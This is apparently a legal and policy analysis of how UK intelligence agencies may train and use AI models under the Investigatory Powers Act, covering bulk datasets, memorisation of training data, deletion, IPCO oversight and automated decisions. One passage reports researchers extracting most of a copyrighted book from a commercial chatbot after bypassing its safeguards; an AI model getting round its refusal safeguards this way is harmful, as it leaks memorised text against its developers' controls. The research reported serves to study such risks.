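| What the commissioner reviews | Necessity, proportionality and operational purposes | Whether the privacy test is met | Necessity and proportionality |

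### Three datasets under the rules

The section 226A factors give quite different results for a published news archive, a collection of scraped social media posts and a set of leaked medical records.

| Factor | News archive | Scraped posts | Leaked medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data | Mostly public affairs | Mixed | Very private |
| Made public by the people concerned | Sometimes | Often, but not by everyone mentioned | No |
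| Editorial control | Yes | No | No |
| Widely known | Mostly | A few posts | No |
| Already used in public | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly |
| Likely regime | Part 7A | Part 7, or Part 7A if only for training | Part 7, specific warrant |

The news archive is easy to classify. *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code of practice for Part 7A, gives news articles as an example of data that qualifies. MI5 could probably place the archive in an approved category and start work without asking a commissioner. Old newspapers contain some painful private details, but the code allows a large dataset to include a small amount of more private material, which the agency must deal with if it finds it.

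The social media posts are much harder to classify. People post about their friends and children as well as themselves, and a post with twelve readers is not well known. But if companies and universities already use the collection widely, that favours the lighter rules. No single factor is decisive, but if MI5 wants to search the posts for suspects, Part 7 looks like the right regime, with a specific warrant if many of the posts reveal religion or politics.

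Whether the posts qualify for Part 7A may change if MI5 wants them only to train a model. Under the *Bulk personal datasets* code, some data that would not normally qualify may do so if the agency will use it only to develop capabilities, such as by building and testing machine-learning models. Anderson had thought the intended use might be relevant, but the agencies gave him no developed case for it and he did not pursue the idea. Parliament then let agencies define a category of datasets by how they will use the data, and the code applies the same idea to the privacy test itself.

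This approach has some basis in case law. In a 2008 case about photographs of J. K. Rowling's young son, the Court of Appeal counted the purpose of an intrusion among the factors that determine what privacy a person can reasonably expect. A developer who trains a translation model on a million posts isn't trying to learn about anyone in them, but that purpose doesn't control what the model retains, and someone may later use the model to find out about those people.

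Anderson discussed a case similar to that of the leaked records, in which hackers put highly sensitive data on an obscure part of the dark web. The data is available to anyone who finds it, but almost every other factor counts against applying the lighter rules. He thought it fairer to weigh all the factors together than to decide on availability alone. An agency that wanted such records would need a specific warrant under Part 7.

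Part 7 also has a stricter test for health records, which a minister can let an agency hold only in "exceptional and compelling circumstances". This test may not cover leaked records, because section 206 defines a health record as one the agency obtained from a health professional, a health service body or someone acting for them. If MI6 downloaded stolen hospital files from a criminal forum, the files would not seem to meet that definition, although their contents would be just as private. The minister and commissioner would still have to apply the ordinary tests and consider how sensitive the data is.

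### What a trained model keeps

Suppose MI6 gets a specific warrant for the leaked records of ten million patients in a foreign country. It trains a model on the records to interpret medical notes in that country's language, then deletes them when the warrant expires. MI6 still has the model, and how much of the patients' data remains depends on how much the model memorised.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the capacity of language models by training them on random data, which has no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising it. It found that GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text that exceeded this capacity memorised less of each document and relied more on general patterns.

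By that estimate, a model with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is 45 bytes for each of ten million patients, enough for a name and a short diagnosis but not a medical history. If the average record contained 5,000 bytes of text, the model could hold less than 1% of the total. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 3,150 bytes per patient if it stored nothing else and the estimate held at that size, but the largest model in the study had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

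Models memorise some texts far better than others, so an individual patient's risk could be well above the average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book but little of most other books tested. One likely reason is that passages from famous books are repeated all over the internet. Most patients' files would appear only once in the leak, but a patient with a long illness, whose name and diagnosis recur in hundreds of letters, would be at greater risk.

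Companies often train their chatbots to refuse requests for memorised text, but this gives only partial protection. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted about 96% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, though only 4% from GPT-4.1. MI6 would not have to bypass safeguards in a model it had built itself.

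Research on medical models is closer to this case. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests to separate memorisation of a particular patient's data from ordinary medical inference. A model that guesses that a diabetic takes insulin has not necessarily memorised anyone's prescription. The researchers found that a model was more likely to reveal something about a patient if the questioner already knew a lot about them. This is a bad sign for intelligence work, since an agency often knows a lot about the people it investigates.

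Developers can reduce memorisation with differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single example has much influence on the model. Google trained a billion-parameter model called VaultGemma this way in 2025 and detected no memorised text in its tests. The method reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

### Whether the model is itself a dataset

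If MI6's model counted as a bulk personal dataset, MI6 would need a warrant to keep it. Whether the model meets the first condition in section 199 depends partly on what it memorised from its training data. Its parameters are information, but they include personal data only if someone could extract facts about identifiable patients from them.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, took a similar view in December 2024, advising that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it is insignificant. The opinion does not bind British agencies, but Part 7 takes its definition of personal data from a British law very similar to the EU's.

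Courts have disagreed about a related question in copyright law, which is whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled against Getty Images, holding that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. These were first-instance rulings under different laws, but they suggest that a British court would want evidence of what a particular model can reproduce.

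Even a model full of memorised records is a poor match for the other conditions in section 199. An agency has to "obtain" a dataset, but MI6 made this model. The agency must also hold the dataset in order to analyse it, but MI6 holds the model to analyse other documents. MI6 could argue that the model is like an experienced analyst who remembers a few of the files they have read, and that an agency doesn't need a warrant for an analyst's memory.

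The opposing argument is that MI6 did obtain the patients' information and has merely changed its form. Nobody would accept that an agency could escape Part 7 by compressing a dataset. This argument is convincing if officers ask the model about particular patients, since they would then be using it as a database. It is much weaker if they use the model only to interpret new notes and can learn nothing reliable from it about the old ones.

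A court might also worry that, under a broad reading, commercial language models would count as bulk personal datasets because they have memorised some personal data from the web, mostly about people of no interest to MI6. An agency might then need an authorisation to keep an ordinary translation tool. The most sensible test would be whether someone can extract a substantial amount of personal data from the model, but section 199 doesn't use that test.

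The *Bulk personal datasets* code describes a simpler derived product, the "targeted dataset". An agency can create one by filtering a dataset during its initial examination so that most of the remaining people are of potential interest. The targeted dataset falls outside the rules on bulk personal datasets, and the agency can use it whether or not it keeps the original. MI6 could try to extend this reasoning to models, but training can preserve details about the people of no interest, most of whom a targeted dataset leaves out.

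### Whether training is examination

Part 7 requires separate authority to retain a dataset and to examine it, but neither Part 7 nor Part 7A defines examination. In ordinary English, a computer that processes every word of every record has examined the records. Part 7B supports this reading because it refers to an agency examining a set "electronically". It would also be strange if an officer needed permission to look up one patient but a developer could train a model on all ten million without it.

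Anderson's description of training gives some support to the contrary view. He wrote that developers use the structure of the dataset as a whole and are not looking for individual records of intelligence interest. On this view, examination means finding out what a dataset reveals about particular people, and training is a kind of technical work.

The broad reading seems better, and in any case the code for Part 7A requires an agency to explain what it will use a dataset for. But the broad reading doesn't solve the whole problem, because the main controls in Part 7 apply to the *selection* of data for examination. An analyst who looks up a patient selects that patient's record and must have a good reason. A developer who trains a model on the whole dataset has selected either all ten million records or none. If the developer has selected none, the requirement that each selection be necessary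 and proportionate never applies. If the developer has selected them all, they have to justify using the collection as a whole, and it is hard to see how anyone could consider the patients individually.

Training a model on someone else's computers raises the same difficulty under Part 7B. MI5 might get a warrant to examine a company's customer records on the company's own systems, train a model on them there, and keep the model. The code requires an agency to get a further warrant or authorisation to keep data that itself amounts to a bulk personal dataset. Whether MI5 would need one here again depends on what the model has memorised and whether it counts as a dataset.

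### What deletion achieves

Deleting the original records would still do some good. MI6 could no longer look up patients at will, combine the records with other datasets or train a better model on them later. A thief who broke into its systems would find much less. If the model had memorised little, deletion would achieve most of what Parliament presumably wanted from a time limit.

Deleting the dataset would achieve much less if the model had memorised a lot of it. When the warrant expired, MI6 would have to stop holding the dataset, but nothing in Part 7 expressly requires it to delete or test a model. The twelve-month limit would therefore apply to the complete and accurate data, while MI6 could keep a partial, less reliable version in the model indefinitely. That unreliability is also a risk, because the model could invent a plausible diagnosis that nobody could check against the record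 once the dataset was deleted.

Urgent warrants show the gap more clearly. Suppose a minister issues one on Monday, MI6 trains a model on Tuesday and a commissioner refuses to approve the warrant on Wednesday. The commissioner can impose conditions on the dataset's use or order MI6 to destroy it. Section 210 does not mention anything MI6 has made from the dataset, and what MI6 did before the refusal stays lawful. Unless the model is itself a dataset, the commissioner has no clear power under that section to order MI6 to destroy the model.

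Part 7A has a similar problem. If an officer finds that part of a dataset is too private for the lighter rules, the agency must stop using that part and either delete it or seek a warrant under Part 7. Section 226D contains no instructions for models the agency has already trained on that part.

Limits on use have the same weakness. If an agency authorises a category of datasets for research and capability development, it can't use them for anything else without separate authority. But this restriction applies to the datasets, not to a model trained on them, which the agency would normally want to use in investigations.

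If the model contained personal data, the Data Protection Act would still apply, including the rule against keeping data longer than necessary. The ministers' certificates exempting MI5 and MI6 from parts of the Act do not cover that rule. Article 8 would also apply. Either law could require MI6 to delete or retrain the model, but neither involves a warrant that expires, so no one would have to reconsider every year whether to keep it.

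### Whether the Act's general tests are enough

Privacy International argues that AI undermines existing safeguards because it can learn and retain so much information and because its reasoning is opaque. It cites how the Investigatory Powers Act applies as evidence. The rules on deletion support its point about retention, at least for models that memorise their training data.

The best reply is that the Act is meant to be technology-neutral. It mostly regulates what agencies do with data rather than the tools they use, so that Parliament doesn't have to rewrite the law for each new technology. Whatever the tool, someone must decide whether keeping the data is necessary and proportionate, and section 2 requires them to consider whether less intrusive means would do. In MI6's case, the minister or commissioner could ask what will happen to the model after a year and whether differential privacy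 or synthetic records would work instead, and could refuse the warrant if the answers were poor.

This is a good reply for the leaked medical records, though it relies on somebody thinking to ask about models, because section 205 requires an application to describe only the dataset and the operational purposes for examining it, not any model the agency plans to make. The reply is much weaker for the scraped posts, which are the kind of data the agencies most want for training. If the posts come under Part 7A, the agency itself applies the tests of necessity and proportionality, and the commissioner reviews only people's expectation of privacy.

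The complaint about opaque reasoning concerns the use of a model more than its training. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find the most worrying travellers in a dataset, and it returns fifty names. The analyst can explain why the search was necessary, but perhaps not why the model chose those fifty people. If the analyst opens their records, the Act still requires those selections to be necessary and proportionate, but the model's opacity makes this safeguard harder to apply. It also makes the criminal offence almost irrelevant, because an analyst who doesn't understand why the model picked a name can hardly know that selecting it was wrong.

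Although Anderson supported the lighter rules, he doubted that neutral drafting would be enough for long. He wrote that the Act may have to focus less on how agencies acquire and retain bulk data and more on how they use it, including how they apply AI to it. He also thought the Act might need to cover matters beyond privacy, such as fairness and discrimination, and that Parliament would probably have to replace the whole Act for the 2030s. His view is close to Privacy International's criticism.

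The government could partly close the gap over trained models without a new Act by revising its codes of practice. The codes could require an agency to state in every application for training data whether it will keep the model after deleting the dataset, and to test what the model has memorised before the deletion. Parliament would probably still need to amend section 199 to make clear that an agency which can extract people's records from a model is still retaining them.

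## Who oversees the agencies' use of AI

In its essay, Privacy International writes that intelligence agencies "operate in secret with minimal oversight". The remark is general, but the essay's main example is the UK, where ministers take nearly the opposite view. Jarvis told IPCO's conference that the Investigatory Powers Act had introduced a "world-leading" system of independent oversight.

Oversight of the UK agencies is not "minimal" if measured by the number of people who check their work. Whether those people could find a fault in an AI system is harder to judge and depends on the kind of oversight.

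### Five bodies and four kinds of oversight

Oversight is independent when the people who do it don't work for the agency or take orders from it. Five UK bodies share the four parts of this oversight: approving an intrusive act beforehand, inspecting the agency's work afterwards, giving a remedy to anyone the agency has wronged, and reporting to the public.

| Body | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
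| Judicial Commissioners | Approve warrants and some dataset authorisations beforehand | They depend on what the agency puts in its application |
| IPCO's inspectors | Check records and systems afterwards; IPCO reports every year | They see a sample, and rely on the agency to be open |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Hears complaints; can award compensation, quash warrants and order an agency to destroy records | Somebody has to complain |
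| Intelligence and Security Committee | Examines the agencies' policy, spending and some past operations; reports to Parliament | It does not investigate individual complaints |
| Information Commissioner | Regulates data protection | National security certificates remove many of its powers |

### Approval beforehand

IPCO, Sir Brian Leveson's office, has already considered whether an agency's plan to use data only to train models can help it qualify for the lighter rules on bulk personal datasets, and it was more cautious than the Home Office's code of practice. In its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO agreed that the intended use is relevant, but said that building a model does not necessarily count in favour of the lighter rules and that some models' purposes might count against them.

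IPCO's reasoning is a useful check on the agencies' wish for easier access to training data. If an agency wanted to train a translation model and a model for spotting extremists on the same social media posts, the lighter rules would be much easier to justify for the translation model. Shortly before those rules took effect, the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories of datasets, and IPCO raised concerns about the definitions.

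The commissioners have less control over what analysts do under a bulk warrant, and little say over the questions analysts put to a language model once the warrant is approved. IPCO reports that the agencies rely on the full range of operational purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. It was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test, but was discussing with the government whether those for bulk interception should be more specific.

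IPCO also expected problems with datasets that an agency examines on another organisation's computers. The agency often won't know exactly what the dataset contains when it applies for the warrant. Auditing the agency's searches later may be impossible, or undesirable because a log on the other organisation's system could reveal whom the agency was looking for.

The judges also have less time. In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days each to 80, which reduced the total by 23%, from 1,350 days a year to 1,040. IPCO expected no reduction in the service for authorisations. That may be right for routine warrants, but judges need extra time to understand an unfamiliar AI system.

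### What IPCO asks about AI

IPCO published two documents on AI in spring 2025. In the first, its "scope of interest", IPCO (2025) said it mainly wanted to understand how AI may increase the number of people public authorities can investigate, and how it may change the intrusion on those people and on everyone else. Privacy International has similar worries about scale and privacy.

Inspectors use the scope of interest to guide their conversations with the authorities they visit. By its 2024 annual report, IPCO had also given them a framework for identifying which uses of AI it oversees, but it was still mostly gathering information. The Dutch review committee and New Zealand's inspector-general have since gone further by publishing findings on how their countries' services use or plan to use AI.

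The second document came from the panel of experts who advise the commissioners on technology. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) builds on the framework by Janjeva and colleagues. It has 26 questions covering four stages of a model's life, then nine more for an overall judgement. These are some of them, in simplified form:

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
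| Concept | Is this a new capability or a step change in scale? Why wouldn't a system of fixed rules do? What would false positives and false negatives lead to? |
| Development | Could the developers use less data? Does the tool intrude more on some communities for reasons unrelated to its purpose? |
| Operation | Do people need to inspect the results, and can they keep up with the volume? |
| Exploitation | Do the results go straight into another model without a person checking them? How do staff report harmful outcomes? |

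An agency that answered the panel's questions honestly would notice if most of its flags were false alarms, or if its tool made five times as many mistakes about one ethnic group as about others. The panel also asks about deleting datasets and results, but it doesn't ask what a model has memorised or what should happen to the model after the agency deletes its training data.

Answering the questions is also voluntary. The panel describes them as a guide with no right or wrong answers, and says they are neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. When the aid came out, IPCO (2025) added that the panel's advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner's decision. A commissioner could still ask an agency for its answers before approving a warrant, and would be sensible to do so.

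Inspectors would have to check whether those answers were true. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 across the roughly 600 public authorities it oversees, including 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, which is hard to call minimal. But the Home Secretary gave it £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*, Leveson said that overseeing AI requires more technical expertise. Any regulator has reasons to ask for more money, but IPCO probably couldn't examine machine-learning systems properly without hiring people who understand them.

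### What the annual reports record

The three agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023. The biggest rise was in MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, from 43 to 113. MI5 had begun to check more carefully the reasons staff enter when they examine a dataset, and most of the errors it found were typing mistakes in details such as a person's contact information. IPCO found no systemic failure in the agencies' errors that year, and no error by any public authority that met the legal definition of a serious error.

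More reported errors can therefore be a sign of better checking. In another case, MI5 found it had not removed access to a covert camera after the authorisation ended, looked for similar mistakes and reported ten more. This is how self-reporting should work, but it makes the totals a poor guide to how often AI goes wrong. MI5's audit can catch an analyst who mistypes a suspect's phone number, but it will probably miss the error if a model picks out the wrong person and the analyst types that person's number correctly.

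IPCO published its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2025* on 29 October 2026, five days before Privacy International's report. Most of the press coverage was about GCHQ's USB sticks, hard drives and other portable storage. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ put the number it could not account for "in the thousands", and that some may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO said it was very concerned, and disappointed at how long GCHQ had taken to investigate.

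The figure is the maximum number of devices that GCHQ "cannot immediately locate", according to the passage quoted in Cybernews' *The UK’s spy agency struggles to locate thousands of USB sticks*. Some headlines went further than IPCO by saying that GCHQ had lost them. GCHQ blames its record-keeping and says it has now taken all the necessary steps. Many of the devices are encrypted or need a PIN, according to TechRadar's *GCHQ has apparently lost thousands of storage devices in recent years*, and IPCO does not allege that any have reached an adversary.

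The devices matter for AI because models are easy to copy. A model with a billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes in a common format and fits on a cheap memory stick. If an agency had to destroy a model it had trained on somebody's medical records, it would need to find every copy. The episode also gives a fair idea of what IPCO can and can't do. IPCO found an embarrassing weakness at GCHQ and made it public, but it had first raised the underlying problems several years earlier, and it cannot fine an agency that is slow to fix them.

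Another of the report's findings about GCHQ is much closer to what Privacy International fears. GCHQ searches for previously unknown people of interest, typically in communications data, a process it calls target discovery. An internet application with few users worked in an unusual way that made GCHQ's method unreliable, and GCHQ did not realise. Martin says that as a result, in a small number of cases, innocent people were "wrongly suspected of being involved in terrorism-related criminality". Officers stopped five people at ports or airports, detained them, downloaded the contents of their devices and took their biometrics.

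IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted to limit the effects as soon as it found out. It commented that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". Nothing in the published account suggests that the method used AI, but an AI model could easily make the same kind of mistake. It could learn that a pattern of traffic usually means contact with a suspect, then apply this to people whose traffic fits the pattern for innocent reasons.

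### Breaches the agencies need not report

In its 2024 report, IPCO listed gaps that Parliament left when it amended the Investigatory Powers Act. One concerns personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, destruction or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An intelligence agency must normally tell the Information Commissioner about a serious breach. But section 108 of the Data Protection Act removes this duty if the breach is also a "relevant error" under the Investigatory Powers Act, which the agency reports to IPCO instead.

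IPCO wrote that it could not see the reason for this exception. It has no role in enforcing data protection law and cannot use the Information Commissioner's powers. The Information Commissioner might never learn of a serious breach unless IPCO passed it on, and IPCO thought itself badly placed to do that because the details could be sensitive. IPCO's *Policy Documents* include a 2021 agreement between the two regulators on sharing information, but this is weaker than a duty to report.

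An independent body still learns of these breaches, but it can't enforce the law the agencies may have broken. Parliament could remove the exception with a short amendment, but this would achieve less than it appears to, because the certificates for MI5 and MI6 also disapply most of the regulator's enforcement powers. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the regulator's call for evidence on AI agents, which opened in October 2026. The expectations in that call concern the UK GDPR, whereas the intelligence agencies have their own regime.

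IPCO's other example was intelligence that GCHQ receives from foreign partners. GCHQ would have to notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek approval if it intercepted a lawyer's confidential advice under its own warrant, but the law does not require this when a partner sends it the same advice. GCHQ voluntarily treats both cases the same way, and Leveson has asked the government to make this a legal duty.

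### How faults have come to light

Privacy International has spent years uncovering serious faults, so its own cases are a good test of whether oversight finds them. It brings its cases mainly to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where anyone can complain for free. The tribunal can examine secret evidence that the complainant never sees. If it finds nothing unlawful, it says only that it has made no determination in the complainant's favour, which could mean that the agency held nothing about them or that it held a great deal lawfully.

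In March 2015, in an inquiry that followed Edward Snowden's leaks, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee disclosed that the agencies held bulk personal datasets. Privacy International sued a few months later, and in 2016 the tribunal ruled that the agencies' bulk collection had been unlawful for years. In 2018, as the case continued, the government admitted that the agencies had unlawfully held data about Privacy International itself and that MI5 had examined some of it. The group would almost certainly not have found this out without suing.

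In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully kept intercepted data. MI5 had reported the fault to IPCO itself, but only in early 2019, years after its own staff had noticed problems. During that delay, Judicial Commissioners had been approving warrants on the understanding that MI5 was handling the data properly. Many of the details came out in summer 2019, in a separate case that Liberty had brought.

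None of these faults became public through a routine inspection, partly because the cases were drawn from a campaign group's lawsuits. Inspectors and the agencies' own staff find hundreds of smaller errors every year. But the cases suggest that the largest failures can last for years despite independent oversight. Some take much longer to emerge. In November 2025 the tribunal heard that MI5 had unlawfully sought a BBC reporter's phone records at least four times between 2006 and 2009 (Computer Weekly, *Top 10 surveillance, journalism and encryption stories of 2025*, 2025).

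Inspection also depends on agencies telling the truth, and MI5 did not in the case of Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi informant. MI5 told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether he was an agent, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer knew what he had done and failed to report it, others at MI5 knew too, and MI5 repeated the false account to IPCO without checking it properly. Leveson said that such failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

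In 2022, IPCO's inspectors did find significant failings in another part of the same case, MI5's management of Agent X as a source, and IPCO required immediate changes. The inspectors could find those failings in MI5's files, but they relied on MI5's word about what the officer had told the journalist.

Authorities have withheld information in other cases. Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists* reported that the Police Service of Northern Ireland did not tell inspectors about two covert operations against journalists, in 2018 and 2023, until the operations became public. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to let Leveson see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024.

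This dependence on candour is a bigger problem with AI. An officer usually knows whether he has spoken to a journalist, but the Dutch review showed that staff may not know which of their systems contain AI. An agency could therefore give IPCO a wrong answer about its models in good faith.

The tribunal has recently become less willing to accept secrecy for its own sake. On 19 November 2026 it ordered the government to say whether it had given Apple a secret notice, reportedly to weaken the encryption of its services. Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order* explains that the government had already admitted to reporters and American officials that the notice existed, and had not given detailed evidence that confirming it would harm national security. The ruling will probably help less with AI, because the agencies' heads have spoken about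 AI only in general terms, so a claimant who asked about a particular tool would have no earlier admission to rely on.

### Reports to Parliament and the public

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, who can see classified material. According to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the committee oversees seven organisations: the three agencies, and the intelligence and security parts of the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office and the Home Office. Of the five bodies, it is the best placed to ask whether the agencies should buy or build a certain kind of AI at all, since the others mostly ask whether the agencies have followed the rules.

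The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has limited capacity to oversee the agencies' use of AI. Between July 2023 and March 2025 it published two inquiry reports, on China and on international partnerships, and worked on two more, on Iran and on cloud technologies. The cloud inquiry is relevant to AI because the agencies would run many of their larger models on cloud systems. In a press notice, the ISC (2025) complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs that the government was acting on this.

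IPCO's annual reports give the public more detail, but they come out late. The *Annual Reports* page shows that the report on 2023 was published in May 2025 and the report on 2024 in December 2025. The report on 2025 was quicker, appearing ten months after the year ended. AI changes a great deal in that time, so when readers learn of a problem with a tool, the agency may already have replaced it.

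The reports seem to be fairly complete accounts of what Leveson wants to tell the Prime Minister. In earlier years he wrote separately about matters too sensitive to publish, but he didn't need to for 2024. Outsiders can't check the inspections behind the reports, though. The 2024 amendments added IPCO to the list of security bodies in the Freedom of Information Act, so a public authority no longer has to release material that IPCO has given it. Leveson says he still intends to be as open as he can.

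### A person wrongly flagged

In a hypothetical case, GCHQ runs a model over intercepted data to find people in contact with a terrorist cell. The model flags a nurse in Leeds because an app on her phone passes other people's internet traffic through the phone. GCHQ gives her name to MI5, which looks through her records. Officers stop her at Manchester Airport, copy the contents of her phone, find nothing and let her go, and nobody ever tells her about the model.

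A Judicial Commissioner approved GCHQ's bulk warrant before the model had produced her name, so could not have considered her case. If MI5 had wanted to intercept her calls, it would have needed a targeted warrant, and a second commissioner would have reviewed the evidence against her. That review would have been the best chance to catch the mistake early, but the application might have said only that intelligence linked her to the cell, without mentioning that a model had made the link or how often the model was wrong. The airport stop doesn't need a commissioner's approval.

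IPCO's inspectors might later read the file of a woman flagged by GCHQ's model and ask how GCHQ had found her. This is unlikely, because they can read only a small fraction of the files, and hers might look entirely in order. They would do better to examine the model by asking GCHQ how many of the people it flagged turned out to be innocent and what happened to them. The advisory panel's questions about false positives and harmful outcomes would help, if GCHQ had kept the figures.

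The agencies are the most likely to notice the fault. MI5 knows that the search of her phone found nothing, and if it tells GCHQ about several such cases, someone may look for a common cause. A staff member who spotted the fault but could not get a manager to act could also report it to IPCO, which accepts disclosures from current and former employees of the authorities it oversees. IPCO received only three new disclosures in 2024, none about the intelligence agencies.

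Even if IPCO learnt of the mistake, it might not have to tell the person affected. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must inform a person of a "serious error" only if this is in the public interest. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* defines a relevant error as one that an authority makes in complying with a legal requirement that a Judicial Commissioner reviews, and that is of a kind described in a code of practice. A relevant error is serious if it causes someone significant prejudice or harm. Under the Act, a breach of a person's human rights is not enough by itself to make an error serious.

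Being detained and having her phone copied could well count as significant harm, but it is less clear that there was a relevant error. If GCHQ had a valid warrant, a proper purpose and a reasonable belief that its model worked, it may have complied with every requirement and still identified the wrong person. IPCO's remark that intelligence can be wrong suggests that it saw the real misidentifications of 2025 in this way.

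Older cases show how odd the distinction can be. *Report published on use of covert powers* (Jacques, 2022) described 29 serious error investigations in 2020. Four involved significant harm, and all four of those involved identifying which customer had been using a particular internet address. Someone wrongly arrested because an officer mistyped an address may have a right to know, but someone wrongly detained because a model misread a pattern may not, even though the harm is much the same.

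The nurse could complain to the tribunal because she knows about the stop. The tribunal could make GCHQ and MI5 show it their files, and it might then discover the model's role. But its job is to decide whether they acted lawfully. If they did, she would get the standard reply and learn nothing. If MI5 had only read her records and opened a file, and nobody had stopped her at the airport, she would have had no reason to complain. In 2016 the tribunal also ruled that people who challenge bulk surveillance must show that something about their own situation puts them at risk of it.

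The Information Commissioner could do little for her. She could ask MI5 for her data, but MI5 would probably neither confirm nor deny holding any, and its certificate exempts it from the duty to keep data accurate. The ISC does not take up individual cases, though it might examine target discovery as a general method if IPCO's findings worried its members.

The agencies could make such mistakes easier to find by recording in each file whether the name first came from a model. IPCO's inspectors could then ask for every file from a given year that began with a name from a model, and count how many produced nothing useful.

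## Automated decisions and the call for prohibitions

Privacy International ends its report by asking for more effective safeguards and for outright bans, especially on automated decisions.

Privacy International had given more examples in September 2026, when it answered a government call for evidence on data regulation. *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* lists live biometric identification, sentiment analysis and behavioural prediction among the uses that the UK should ban outright. The call was about data regulation in general, but the group also includes sentiment analysis and prediction in its account of what the agencies are likely doing.

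A ban on automated decisions would let an agency use any tool as long as a person made the decision, while a ban on sentiment analysis would rule out the tool even if an analyst carefully checked every result. The two bans therefore need separate arguments, and the case for banning automated decisions is much better.

### The rights in sections 96 to 98

Automated decisions are a fairly small part of how people use AI. Amnesty International (2025) reserves "automated decision-making" for systems with no human involvement, and uses "algorithmic decision-making" for a wider group that includes systems that only support a decision. If MI6 uses a model to translate a letter and an officer then decides to recruit its author, the decision is not automated. Most of the uses that agency heads have described in public also leave the decision to a person.

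Under section 96 of the Data Protection Act 2018, an agency may not rely on automated processing alone to take a decision that significantly affects someone. A decision with legal effects always counts as significant. Exceptions apply where the person consents, the decision concerns a contract with them, or the law requires or authorises it.

The exception for decisions authorised by law could be very wide. The agencies do almost everything under some statutory power, so MI5 could argue that its general function of protecting national security is enough authority. The section doesn't settle whether it is, and a court might require Parliament to have authorised this type of decision more specifically.

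If an agency relies on that exception, section 97 requires it to tell the person about the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then has a month to ask the agency to reconsider or to take a new decision that isn't fully automated, and the agency has a month to reply.

Section 98 is broader because it also covers decisions that people take. Whenever an agency applies the results of processing to someone, that person can ask for the reasoning behind the processing. An agency that used an opaque model might struggle to answer even if it wanted to.

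An agency can claim exemption from all three sections where national security requires it, and the certificates for MI5 and MI6 cover the main rights. Secrecy explains why MI5 can't tell a suspected spy that a model has picked him out, but it doesn't explain the exemption from section 96's ban on leaving the decision to a machine, because MI5 could obey that ban without alerting anyone.

### What the 2025 Act changed

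The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies and ordinary public bodies make automated decisions much more freely than before, unless they use sensitive data. They must tell the person affected, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention. In their June 2025 letter, which Statewatch published, Privacy International and other groups objected that the change diminished people's rights. Privacy International added in its September submission that it shifts the burden from the organisation to the person affected.

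The 2025 Act also introduced the phrase "meaningful human involvement". For most organisations and for the police, a decision is solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

An extra rule applies to police forces when telling a suspect about an automated decision would obstruct an investigation. The force can withhold the information, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A force could avoid this reconsideration only by claiming the wider national security exemption that the 2025 Act gave the police.

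The three rights still apply to the agencies, but the 2025 Act appears to have given the agencies a weaker definition of an automated decision. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have stopped the machine but never looked at its results had that opportunity, so the decision would not count as automated, even though the officer was not meaningfully involved. Part 4 also has no equivalent of the police duty to reconsider a decision in secret. Parliament could add that duty to Part 4 with little risk to security, because the suspect would learn nothing.

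### What meaningful involvement would require

According to Legal Cheek, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights believes that having a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the AI's output. An analyst also needs enough time to review a flag and the authority to reject it if it is wrong. Three hypothetical cases show how much depends on the details.

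Suppose a model ranks 10,000 people by how closely their travel resembles that of known terrorist recruits, and an MI5 analyst reads only the top 50 files. The ranking determines whose files the analyst opens, and opening a file is an intrusion even if nothing comes of it. MI5 could still say that a person made every decision, because the analyst decides what to do about each of the 50.

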